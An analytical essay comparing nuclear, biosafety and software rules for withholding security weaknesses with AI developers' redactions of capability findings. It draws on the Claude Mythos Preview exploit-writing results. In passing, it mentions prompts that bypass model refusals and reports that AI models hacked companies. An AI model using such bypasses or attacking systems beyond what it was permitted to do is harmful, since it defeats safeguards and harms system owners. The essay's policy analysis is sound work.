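# Why withholding facility vulnerabilities differs from withholding AI capability findings

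## The argument for keeping AI findings secret as other fields do

In a frontier AI safety report, a company that builds one of the most capable AI models describes what harm the model could do, what the company has done to prevent it, and how much risk it thinks remains. These reports have several names, including "system card", "model card" and "risk report". Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model and a Risk Report every three to six months. The Risk Report covers all its models in public use and certain internal ones. It must describe the threats the company considered, the test results for each model, and the safeguards, which are measures such as refusal training or answer filters that stop a model from giving dangerous help. It must also explain why the company believes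 the benefits justify the risk.

AI companies do not make all of their test results public, and one defence of this is that older fields keep similar secrets. The operator of a nuclear plant does not publish the weaknesses in its alarm system, a laboratory that handles lethal pathogens keeps its security plan to itself, and a software vendor usually withholds the details of a flaw until it has a fix. On this view, an AI company that withholds a dangerous test result is behaving as any responsible operator would.

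### What developers leave out, and why

Some of the gaps are labelled as redactions, meaning that a fuller version of the document exists. Anthropic has committed to disclosing each redaction in its Risk Reports and to trying to justify it briefly. The contents list of the first report, published in February 2026, has an entry reading only "[Appendix redacted]". The company cut an entire incident from the August 2026 edition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic had one of its own models critique the draft and published the result. According to that critique, the missing incident was among the most informative about model alignment (whether models behave as their makers intend), and the company could have printed an abstracted version.

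Other omissions are not labelled. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports with STREAM, a checklist of details that reports on chemical and biological tests should include. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part, for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19 at best, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23. A low count may reflect caution, but it could also result from haste or lack of space. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes a question about how developers balance transparency against security, privacy and misuse when they decide which details to disclose.

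Anthropic's policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redaction, without claiming that the list is complete. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on a single model, gives two reasons. The company cut text that it expected to increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic thus weighs commercial secrecy against the public benefit of disclosure, but states no such test for misuse. The policy partly makes up for this by having outside reviewers judge whether the redactions as a whole strike a reasonable balance.

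Of the reasons for withholding AI findings, only misuse and security are comparable to a nuclear plant's reasons for secrecy. Misuse means the text would help someone do harm with an AI model. Security means it would help an intruder get at the developer's systems or defeat its safeguards. Trade secrets are excluded because keeping them protects the company, whereas secrecy about a reactor's alarms protects the people who live near it. These reasons can overlap in a single paragraph. A description of elicitation (the prompts and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do) would interest both an attacker and a commercial rival, and a reader of the public version cannot always tell which the company had in mind.

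### An alarm gap and a test result

A facility vulnerability is a weakness in the protection of a specific site. Suppose the motion sensors along a plant's north fence miss a short stretch behind a transformer. Knowing this would greatly help someone planning to enter that plant, but no other. Because the gap is at a known location, a technician can go there and fix it.

A capability finding is a result about what an AI model can do. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, at a cost that could fall below $50 a run. Each flaw is in a particular program whose maintainer can repair it, but no maintainer can make a similar repair in response to the finding that a model can do this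 at low cost.

Philosophy supplies a vocabulary for the difference. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so does harm or enables someone to do it. He then sorted such hazards by the form the information takes:

- A data hazard lies in specific data. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
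- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, without the details. A competent team might need little more than the thought of building a bomb around a fission reaction. Sometimes a bare demonstration that a thing is possible makes it likelier that others will try it and succeed.
- An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a potent idea or piece of data, even one already in print. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search among them. Pointing to the good ones shortens the search.

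The alarm gap is a data hazard, since nobody can exploit it without knowing its location. A capability finding is mostly an idea hazard and an attention hazard. A published success rate at writing software attacks shows that AI models can write them, and may lead people to try who had not thought of it, but it does not include a usable attack. AI developers worry about this effect in roughly Bostrom's terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, addresses it in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a brief on tests of whether AI could help make biological weapons. The Forum reserves only specific model vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets for private disclosure, and allows research questions in public reports. But it also warns that any reporting on such tests may raise awareness of how to misuse AI, and so increase the risk the tests are meant to measure.

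As the Forum's private tier shows, AI companies also have facility vulnerabilities, or something close to them. A prompt that reliably gets a model past its refusals is a weakness in a specific system, and the developer can work on a fix. So the comparison with nuclear plants may hold for one paragraph of a safety report but not the next.

Bostrom's typology classifies information by how specific it is, not by whether anyone can correct the weakness it reveals. A pathogen's genome, for example, is extremely specific, yet nobody can patch it. Bostrom also did not offer the typology as a case for secrecy. He declined to estimate how common or serious the harms from information are, or how they compare with its benefits. He warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. A labelled redaction in a chapter on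 biological weapons carries this risk because anyone can notice it.

### The argument in four premises

Developers rarely spell the comparison out. Anthropic's redaction rules give reasons without naming another field. The clearest case of a developer borrowing from one is from 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generates text, and held back the larger versions for fear that people would mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report. The phrase comes from computer security, where the person who finds a flaw tells the software maker first and the public later. OpenAI was withholding a model, of course, rather than a finding about one, and its borrowed phrase came from software and had nothing to do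 with reactors. Still, the reasoning carries over to safety reports easily enough. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

Premise 1: Publishing the item would help attackers more than it would help defenders.

Premise 2: Leaving the item out of the public version keeps attackers from having it.

Premise 3: The secrecy ends when someone corrects the weakness.

Premise 4: Until then, a competent authority sees the full version.

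Conclusion: Leaving the item out protects the public, and costs the public little.

The alarm gap satisfies all four conditions. Knowing where it is would help an intruder but would only worry the plant's neighbours. Few outsiders would find it on their own. It needs to stay secret only until the operator installs another sensor, and in the meantime an inspector who has the full security plan can ask why the operator has not yet done so.

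Premises 1 and 2 explain how secrecy helps. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the first in terms of the "offence-defence balance" of a piece of knowledge, which is how useful it is to attackers relative to defenders. They cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who observed that militaries do not publish the location of their land mines because outsiders have little to teach them about it. They discuss the second in terms of "counterfactual possession", which means that the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it independently or hearing it from other attackers. They also cite Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel's analysis of whether a government should publish weaknesses in commercial nuclear power plants. Even there, whether secrecy was the right policy depended on how likely attackers were to have the knowledge already and on whether the government could use openness to find and fix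 further weaknesses.

Premises 3 and 4 limit the harm done by secrecy. Someone who gave up Premise 3 could still favour secrecy, but it would have no end date, which is harder to defend than a delay. Premise 4 concerns accountability. If nobody outside the company sees the full version, the public has to take the company's word for both the risk and the need for secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework weighs only security, but they note that outsiders need some view of what laboratories are doing to hold them to account, and that openness provides it.

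### Three objections

The objection from generality, which is directed at Premise 3, is that a capability finding describes a power that could be used against many targets, so there is no single weakness to fix and no date on which the secrecy would end. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's old and useful habit of taking a familiar voice as proof of identity, which no vendor can fix with an update.

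Generality also bears on Premise 1, which it could either weaken or strengthen. If the possible targets are everywhere, so are the people who might want a warning, and publishing an AI finding could help more defenders than publishing a gap in one facility's fence. But if those defenders have no good countermeasure, the warning helps them little and still informs attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe lean towards the second possibility, so on their account generality strengthens Premise 1 even though it weakens Premise 3.

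The objection from fast diffusion targets Premise 2. A company can keep its test result to itself, but other developers may soon build models with the same ability, including open-weight models that anyone can download and test at home. Two master's students at Brown University made this point against OpenAI in 2019. They replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious actor could do the same, which they argued made partial publication futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also argued that OpenAI's own comparison with software worked against it, because software delays before publication are often only about a month and OpenAI's lasted several.

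Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all wrongdoers, not just the most capable, who would manage anyway. Publication matters most to people of middling ability, who can apply a piece of knowledge but not discover it. They also reject the excuse that a rival will publish soon. A researcher should ask what decision would be right for the whole field, since otherwise everyone may publish because everyone else will. The strength of these replies depends on how long the delay actually lasts. In 2011 Bostrom speculated that a country may be unable to keep weapons secret for more than about one generation beyond its enemy's level.

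One objection to Premise 4 is that AI companies are not licensed. Where an activity may not legally start or continue without a regulator's permission, the regulator can insist on seeing the full file. AI companies mostly choose who sees their full findings. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the company showed all the redacted text to METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and asked it whether the redactions were appropriate. That is a real check, but Anthropic set it up voluntarily. After Anthropic's models hacked three companies, Rep. Casar's office (2026) in the US Congress published a letter complaining that Anthropic had yet to release the relevant logs, and in a follow-up letter the office listed questions that the company had still not fully answered. Governments do have other powers, though. The Future of Life Institute records that in June 2026 the US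 Commerce Department used export-control law to order the suspension of an Anthropic model within days of its public release. A body with no power to license might also be able to do the job that Premise 4 requires, if it had the access and the competence.

### Critics of the borrowed comparison

In 2019, AI developers drew different lessons from computer security. OpenAI took it as a reason to delay releasing its model. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that generates fake news for research, and justified publishing it with arguments common in computer security: malicious actors would build their own anyway, defenders need to study the attack, and security through obscurity does not work. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he later released his own team's model, he accepted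 that they were dangerous but cited information security research as a reason to make them accessible.

Shevlane and Dafoe object to applying the lessons of software disclosure directly to AI: "We caution against AI researchers treating these lessons as immediately applicable". They consider software a special case because a patch often takes only weeks, resolves the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Without those conditions, the reasons for publishing after a short delay no longer hold. They tentatively judge that the security value of publishing AI research will be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases", and more often so than in computer security. They compare AI with 1960s research on uranium enrichment, among other cases. They argue that publishing that research would have made it easier for countries such as India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities,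 but would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

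## How nuclear, biosafety and software rules protect a known weakness

The alarm gap behind the transformer is hypothetical, but US law specifies in some detail how to handle a real one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's commercial reactors and writes their security rules. Details of plant security fall into a legal category called Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but open only to vetted people who need it. Section 73.22 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Safeguards Information*, sets the detailed rules for reactors, fuel factories, enrichment plants, spent fuel stores and certain shipments. It does not cover Restricted Data, the classified category that includes the design of nuclear weapons.

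### One gap in a fence, from discovery to release

Nuclear plant operators look for weaknesses through drills and through force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tests the guards. They then enter any faults into a corrective action programme. A reactor operator must now hold four tactical drills a year, and every member of every guard shift must take part in a force-on-force exercise annually. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed overhaul of the security rules, would reduce this to two drills a year and one exercise per guard every three years, on the grounds that operators have mature training programmes with a consistent record. Fewer exercises might still leave some gaps undiscovered for longer, and secrecy offers no protection against an intruder who finds a gap before the operator does.

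If an NRC inspector notices the gap and describes it in a report, that passage becomes Safeguards Information. Paragraph (a)(3)(i) of the rule protects the portions of inspection reports, audits and investigations that contain details of a plant's security system or disclose "uncorrected defects, weaknesses, or vulnerabilities in the system". Since the rule refers to portions, one sensitive passage need not keep the whole report from the public. A document with protected material carries a marking at the top and bottom of each page. Its first page gives the name, title and organisation of the person who decided that it needed protection, so anyone with access knows whom to ask about the decision. That page also gives the date of the decision and warns of civil and criminal penalties.

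To read the passage, a person normally needs a clean result from an FBI criminal records check, a background check that shows they are trustworthy, and an established "need to know". NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2024), a procedure for inspecting how well a plant guards such material, requires the background check to cover at least identity (by fingerprint), employment history, education and personal references. Some occupations are exempt from the checks, but not from the need to know. Inspectors may ask the licensee for a list of everyone with access and ask why each person's job requires it. A guard at a plant in another state, even one with a spotless record, would probably have no need to know about the north fence. Only some of the people with access should have the combination to the cabinet.

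Outsiders have one formal route to the passage. A party to an NRC hearing, such as a local group that opposes a licence, can ask to see Safeguards Information. If the NRC staff hold the information, they decide whether the party has a need to know. Otherwise, whoever created it decides. The presiding officer settles any dispute. The NRC has changed its general hearing procedures for cases it announces from 3 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the new rules no longer require the staff to disclose a hearing file, and they let participants leave nonpublic drafts out of their disclosures. An outside party may therefore have fewer documents to help it work out what to ask for.

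The rule also conceals which documents are secret. The cabinet must not indicate what is inside, and a document posted off site travels in two envelopes, with only the inner one marked "Safeguards Information". This partly addresses Bostrom's worry that visible concealment shows an adversary where to look. The list of protected categories is public, so an attacker can work out that every plant has a confidential alarm layout, but that does not help them find a weakness in a particular layout.

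The licensee must now fix the gap, and the NRC can require this because it licenses the plant. Until the new sensor arrives, the licensee might post a guard behind the transformer, a stopgap the NRC calls a compensatory measure. For sites that hold nuclear material of moderate strategic significance, the NRC proposal would add performance objectives for these measures that apply whenever something security relies on is degraded.

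Once the sensor works, the gap is a corrected defect, and the rule makes its disclosure "subject to an assessment". The assessment considers, among other things, "trending analyses" and how disclosure would affect licensees with similar security systems. The repair ends the automatic protection that an uncorrected defect has, but somebody must still judge whether publication would do harm before anything is released.

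The reference to similar systems matters because repairing a weakness at one plant does not repair it at others. If ten plants bought the same sensor and mounted it in the same way, the first might repair its blind spot before the other nine had looked for theirs. An intruder who read an account of that repair would know what to try at the others. A shared weakness may therefore have to stay secret long after the site where the inspector found it is safe. The rule does not define "trending analyses". Presumably the concern is that a series of corrected faults, each harmless alone, could show where a plant or the whole industry tends to fail.

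Releasing the passage would also disclose the location of an intrusion detector, because it says that the plant put a sensor behind the transformer. The rule protects alarm layouts whether or not they have a defect, so a full account of the repaired gap might never become public. The rule does let the NRC release investigation reports containing general information once the corrective actions are complete, unless another legal ground for withholding them applies.

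The rule does limit indefinite secrecy, because documents "must be removed" from the category when they no longer meet its criteria, so neither the licensee nor the agency may simply leave them there. The NRC makes this decision, or others make it with NRC approval or in consultation with whoever first classed the document as protected. Whoever decides must check that the document does not reveal protected facts in another form or in combination with public material. Under the NRC procedure, inspectors are to check recently released documents for this mistake. But there is no deadline for the decision, and members of the public who do not know about the gap cannot know when to ask for one.

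Premise 3 of the argument for secrecy, that secrecy ends when someone corrects the weakness, is therefore a little too simple even for the nuclear rule, its best example. Under that rule, secrecy may end once someone has corrected the weakness, if publication would not endanger other plants with similar systems.

### Secrets with and without an end date

Shipment schedules are the only item in the rule with a fixed expiry. The schedule and route of a particular shipment of spent fuel or other listed nuclear material are Safeguards Information while an ambush is possible, and they lose that protection 10 days after the last shipment of the current series. If a plant sends out three loads and the last leaves on 20 March, the schedules for all three stop being Safeguards Information on 30 March. It is sensible to protect the first load's schedule until after the last shipment, because the timing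 of one load could help someone predict the next.

The information becomes useless to an attacker because the event is over, even though nobody has repaired anything. Other secrets in the list expire in a similar way. A lock combination loses its value when someone changes the lock, and a patrol timetable when the guards adopt a new one, although an old timetable may still reveal habits.

For most of the list, protection has no such end. Only the paragraph on inspections, audits and investigations mentions defects, and the rest mainly protects security arrangements that work as intended. A plant's overall security plan is Safeguards Information however good it is. The size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack are also Safeguards Information, as is the contingency plan they would follow. If a licensee revises a plan, it must protect the new version, and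 the old one may reveal much of the new one.

Lists of vital equipment are an especially awkward case because they are specific to a site but identify nothing to repair. Security planners work with "target sets", each of which is the smallest combination of equipment, structures and operator actions whose loss would probably cause a serious release of radioactive material. The pumps in a target set matter because of the reactor's design, not because they are defective, and they will matter for as long as the reactor runs that way. The NRC proposal would require designers of new reactors to consider safety and security together and, where possible, solve security problems through engineering. This might remove some target sets from future reactors, but it would do little for plants that are already running.

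The rule also protects information about the limits of communication during transport. If a convoy loses radio contact in a certain valley, for example, that is a weakness in the ordinary sense, and the operator's only remedy may be to choose another road.

The adversary characteristics document differs most from the alarm gap. Nuclear plants must be able to defend themselves against a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers their security forces must be ready for. The public regulation outlines this threat, while the adversary characteristics document and its guidance describe the attackers in detail and are Safeguards Information. The document does not concern one site or one defect, and it has no repair date because no licensee can change what a hypothetical attacker can do. If it leaked, an attacker could learn what level of force the guards have prepared for and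 plan to exceed it.

The document contains general knowledge about capability, and the nuclear field keeps it secret without claiming that a repair is coming. An AI developer looking for a nuclear precedent for withholding a capability finding would therefore do better to cite this document than the gap in the fence. But the precedent depends on the secrecy not keeping the warning from the defenders. The people who must defend against the attackers in the document work for a limited number of licensees, whose security staff can see it because their jobs require it.

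The legal test behind the list also has little to do with repair. For other information within the scope of the underlying statute, the Commission asks whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or the common defence and security, by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. Both permanent and temporary secrets can meet this test, and repair is relevant under the rule only when the information concerns a defect.

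### The pending revision of the nuclear rule

As of 16 July 2026, section 73.22 had last been amended in March 2023. The NRC's proposal of 26 June 2026 would revise the section to change how people send and store Safeguards Information, but would keep the list of what counts as Safeguards Information. The comment period closed on 27 July, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the NRC's schedule, gives 12 January 2027 as the date for the final rule.

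Licensees may currently store and process Safeguards Information only on stand-alone computers that are not connected to any network unauthorised people can use. The proposal would let authorised people view it over a network if the computer holding it is inside a security container and meets federal cybersecurity standards. They could also discuss it over commercial encrypted systems that meet a federal standard, without first asking the NRC to approve the encryption. For electronic transmission, the proposal would require "reasonable assurance", rather than "high assurance", that the information is safe before and after sending.

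The NRC says it has historically expected people to treat this material much like classified information, and that the resulting restrictions are "not consistent with the threat environment". The material is unclassified, and the design basis threat concentrates on non-state attackers. Having to use stand-alone computers also burdens companies designing new reactors, whose engineers need the information to build security into the design. So the agency is now considering how secrecy hinders people who need the information for their work, and it is matching the level of protection to the kind of attacker it expects.

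Under the proposal, a reactor operator would be exempt from most of the main rule on physical security if it could show, without relying on guards or other active measures, that its plant had no achievable target set. It would still have to follow the secrecy rules for Safeguards Information where they applied.

### Biosafety: which laboratory, and where

A US laboratory that holds certain dangerous pathogens or toxins, known as select agents, must register with the federal government. *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (42 U.S.C. § 262a) directs the Secretary of Health and Human Services to list the agents that could pose a severe threat to public health, and to review and republish the list at least every two years. The Secretary chooses them by considering how an agent affects people, how contagious it is, and what treatments and vaccines exist. Publishing the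 list creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since it shows everyone which organisms the government considers most threatening. The law requires publication anyway, presumably because laboratories could hardly obey rules about unnamed agents.

Subsection (h) protects what the public list leaves out. It restricts what federal agencies may release under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets members of the public request government records. The agencies may not release:

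- registration and transfer documents, or information from them that reveals which agent a particular laboratory has, or who or where the laboratory is;
- the national database of registrations, or any similar compilation, so far as it discloses details of specific sites or transfers;
- any part of a record that discloses the security measures at a specific site or for a specific transfer;
- notifications that an agent has escaped, or that someone has lost or stolen it;
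- any part of an inspection report that identifies a particular laboratory, its location or the agent it holds, if the agency determines that disclosure would endanger public health or safety.

The select agent law's provision on inspection reports works almost in the opposite way to the nuclear rule. An NRC inspector who found a security defect at a plant would withhold the defect, while the plant's name could stay public. If an inspector finds a broken steriliser in a laboratory that works with a listed virus, the select agent provision lets the agency remove the laboratory's name, its location and the identity of the virus, but only if it first finds that disclosure would be dangerous. This provision gives the agency no ground for hiding the broken steriliser. If the broken item were the lock on the freezer room, the provision on site-specific security measures would probably let the agency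 withhold that too.

The subsection does not distinguish between corrected and uncorrected faults, and it gives no date on which the protection ends. The lack of an end date is understandable for an address. A laboratory can repair a lock, but the location of a virus remains sensitive until the laboratory moves or destroys the virus. Biosafety rules therefore protect a known site, as the comparison assumes, but they do not guarantee that secrecy will end after a repair. The public usually loses little, because it can still learn what kinds of fault inspectors find.

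Withholding notifications of accidents and thefts is harder to defend on those grounds. A neighbour who files a freedom-of-information request cannot obtain the notification of an escape, even after the laboratory has fixed the cause. The provision on notifications, unlike the one on inspection reports, does not require the agency to find that disclosure would be dangerous. The neighbour might still get the information another way, because the subsection does not authorise withholding information that another federal law or a treaty entitles a person to have.

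The subsection does not change the ordinary disclosure rules for information outside the five prohibited categories. Its examples include general security policies and requirements, and summary or statistical information about registrations, refusals and inspections. An agency could therefore report how many laboratories had failed an inspection without saying which. The select agent law does not prohibit releasing this information, though other exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act may apply.

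A fair number of people in government can see the full records. The health department inspects laboratories and runs the database, and its notice on the registry, HHS's *SORN 09-20-0170*, gives the security classification as "Unclassified". As with Safeguards Information, material can be closed to the public without being classified. The subsection also gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress or its committees. If the government refuses someone access to the agents and that person challenges the decision in court, the judge may read security-sensitive documents in private. If fairness requires that the person be able to respond, the court must let the government delete specified items or provide a summary.

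The law mainly controls access to the pathogens, so secrecy is a secondary protection. A laboratory may give access only to people with a legitimate need, and must send their names to the Attorney General at least once every five years for checks against criminal, immigration and security databases. Someone who discovers the laboratory's address still has to get past the locks and the staff. The subsection does not cover what scientists publish about a pathogen, so it could not have settled the dispute over the H5N1 bird-flu papers.

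### Software: one flaw in every copy

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maintainer before publishing the details. Until then, the flaw may be a zero-day, meaning that nobody who could repair it knows about it. The report includes enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and the maintainer then confirms it, works out which versions contain it, and writes a patch. The two sides usually try to agree on a publication date that allows time to finish the patch. If a deadline passes without a patch, the finder can publish anyway.

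Deadlines vary by policy, but the delay of about a month that Gokaslan cited against OpenAI is short because someone else may find the same flaw independently. The longer the flaw is kept secret, the longer owners cannot protect themselves against that person.

The deadline also partly substitutes for a regulator like the one that oversees nuclear plants, because it pushes the maintainer to fix the flaw. The finder is often an outsider who cannot order a repair but can publish the details, so a maintainer who knows the publication date has a reason to finish the patch before then. An NRC inspector is forbidden to publish the alarm gap, but the agency can make the licensee close it. A company that adopts the software field's secrecy without a deadline, and is under no regulator's orders, faces neither form of pressure.

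The description "a weakness at a known site" doesn't fit software well, because a software flaw is in every copy of the affected version. The flaw is in one respect more specific than the gap in the fence, since the maintainer can often point to the faulty lines of code. But suppose a small program for compressing files is part of 500 products on ten million machines. Someone who knows about a flaw in that program may be able to attack any of those machines they can reach, while the gap in the fence would let them into only one plant.

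After the maintainer writes a patch, each copy of the software stays vulnerable until someone updates it. Many phones and web browsers update automatically, but a hospital scanner that the staff cannot switch off, or a factory controller whose supplier has gone out of business, may run the old code for years. The patch can also reveal the flaw, since a skilled attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. A software maintainer can hardly distribute a patch to millions of strangers in secret, whereas a nuclear licensee can fit a sensor without announcing it.

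Software raises the problem of similar security systems again, on a far larger scale, but the field resolves it the other way. If other plants have the same weakness, that is a reason under the nuclear rule to keep a corrected defect quiet, whereas in software a flaw shared by other machines is a reason to announce it. The difference is probably due to who the defenders are and how they can be reached. The NRC has a list of its licensees and can warn each of them privately, so secrecy harms them less. A software maintainer often has no idea who is running the program, so a public notice may be the only way to tell users to install the patch.

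Both regimes could apply to the same device. Suppose a bug in the alarm panel's software causes the blind stretch of fence. The inspector's passage about the fence is still Safeguards Information, but the people who can write the patch work for the panel's manufacturer, and airports and prisons may use the same panel. Either someone at the manufacturer obtains access to the passage, or the licensee describes the bug without describing the fence. The second option seems better because it gets the bug fixed everywhere while keeping the plant's layout secret. It works only because the general fault can be described separately from the specific location.

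The three regimes differ most in what brings the secrecy to an end:

| Regime | Object protected | Remedy | End of secrecy | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: Safeguards Information | Uncorrected defects at a plant; also alarm layouts, security plans, shipment schedules and the adversary characteristics document | The licensee corrects a defect; plans and the adversary document have no equivalent repair | Case-by-case assessment after correction; 10 days after the last shipment of a series for schedules; no fixed date for plans or the adversary document | People with a need to know who pass the checks or are exempt from them, including NRC inspectors and sometimes parties to a hearing |
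| Biosafety: select agent law | Which laboratory holds which agent, and where; its security measures; notices of release, theft or loss | A laboratory can mend a lock or a procedure, but its location and holdings stay sensitive | No date, and no link to repair | The laboratory and the responsible federal agencies; no authority to withhold from Congress |
| Software: coordinated disclosure | Details of a flaw present in every copy of the affected version | The maintainer writes a patch and each owner installs it | Release of the patch, or a deadline if the patch is late | The finder and the maintainer, then everyone |

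## What an AI capability finding contains, from general result to specific target

Just as a nuclear licensee can report a bug in its alarm panel without describing its fence, an AI developer can split a capability finding into pieces. It can announce that a model writes software attacks but keep back how often it succeeds, or publish the success rate but keep back the flaws that the model attacked. Sorted from the most general to the most specific, the pieces form a ladder of detail with five rungs:

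1. Existence: the fact that a model can do the thing at all.
2. Strength: how often it succeeds, at what cost and with how much human help.
3. Elicitation: the prompts, tools and extra training that testers used to bring the ability out.
4. Test materials: the tasks that testers set, and the answers.
5. Target: the particular weakness that the model found or used.

The alarm gap behind the transformer is only a specific target, while a capability finding usually includes information at every level, from general result to specific target. The developer has to decide separately whether to withhold each level. Anthropic faced these decisions in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally, partly because of its skill at attacking software.

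### Existence and strength

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. Attackers and defenders can learn from this that such a search is worth attempting, but not where any flaw is.

The bare announcement of the model's ability may most help the defenders Anthropic did not contact. Anthropic gave early access to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. The Schneier on Security blog post *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes concentrating access among the largest vendors as sensible, because they could then patch first. The model is probably weaker on less familiar code, such as medical device firmware, industrial control systems and regional banking software, but an attacker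 who knows the field well could still use it to probe systems that Anthropic's engineers lack the knowledge to audit. If Anthropic had kept the model's ability secret, a hospital equipment maker outside the group would have had little reason to prepare.

The best-known figure for the strength of a capability comes from an experiment on Firefox. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found a set of flaws in version 147 of the browser, and Mozilla had repaired all of them in version 148. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to do something forbidden) only twice. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times. The attacks ran against a test version of the browser without its sandbox and other outer defences, so the 181 successes were not break-ins to Firefox as people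 use it.

Cost figures need similar care. The run that uncovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $50. But as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. Someone planning an attack would have to budget for the whole search.

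Attackers can use these numbers to decide whether to invest in a model, and software companies can use them to decide how quickly they must install patches. Carlini and colleagues used their results to argue for shorter patch cycles. Neither use depends on a particular site, so a success rate belongs in the same category as the NRC's adversary characteristics document rather than the alarm gap.

### The search method

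Anthropic also published an outline of how its testers got the model to find security flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a flaw. They had it rank the program's files by how likely each was to contain one, then assigned copies of the model to different files. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and serious.

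A competent security team would probably have come up with something similar, so the outline gives an attacker little. Other readers learn from it that the ability came from the model and not from elaborate tools around it, which they need to know to interpret the scores. Defenders without access to Mythos Preview can use it too. Carlini and colleagues advised them to start searching for flaws with models already on sale, and reported that Opus 4.6 had found serious ones almost everywhere they looked.

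In other cases the method matters more. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of its own choosing, on 21 of them. Only one other model on the scoreboard reached that level, on two flaws and only with a proprietary scaffold, meaning the tools and instructions built around a model. Publishing that scaffold might make other people's models somewhat better at attacking, and it would also give away a trade secret.

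An elicitation method resembles a facility vulnerability when it includes a prompt that bypasses a model's refusals. An instruction to look for flaws one file at a time does not, because it exposes no weakness in the model or in anyone's software.

### Test questions and their answers

The May 2026 tests show how a developer can let outsiders check a score without revealing an unpatched flaw. The tasks in ExploitBench and a larger test, ExploitGym, came from flaws that maintainers had already patched. With a two-hour limit and the main security defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, then gave the results and transcripts to the test's authors, who verified them. For a third test, which covers programs that hold money on a blockchain, Anthropic published the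 tasks and the software for running them.

Other researchers gain most from this openness, since they can repeat the test on another model. But when a test uses old flaws, the model may have read the answers during training. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux. They turned to zero-days largely for this reason, since a model cannot remember a solution that nobody has published.

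Asking for new flaws instead of old ones made the test more convincing, but it also made the answers more dangerous. An answer key for old flaws mostly records past problems. Each correct answer to the new task reveals a current weakness in somebody's software, so the answer key needs the same protection as the passage about the alarm gap.

Details of patched flaws still carry some risk, because users install patches late. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, the model built eight working attacks without human help. Carlini and colleagues chose flaws for their detailed examples that maintainers had patched more than a year earlier.

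Developers sometimes hide test questions only so that future models cannot memorise them. Schools lock up examination papers for the same reason, to keep the test accurate. The reason is respectable, but a developer that relies on it cannot also claim a nuclear plant's justification for hiding the details of its alarms.

### The targets Anthropic withheld

Carlini and colleagues gave technical details of several flaws that maintainers had repaired, including the one in OpenBSD. They withheld details of the rest because more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. These included flaws in every major browser, and for some findings they did not name the program.

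At this level, disclosing an AI capability finding is nearly the same as disclosing an ordinary software vulnerability. Anthropic had found flaws in other people's programs and followed coordinated disclosure, as an outside researcher would. Using an AI model to find the flaws changed how many there were to report, but each one still had a location in the code and usually someone who could fix it.

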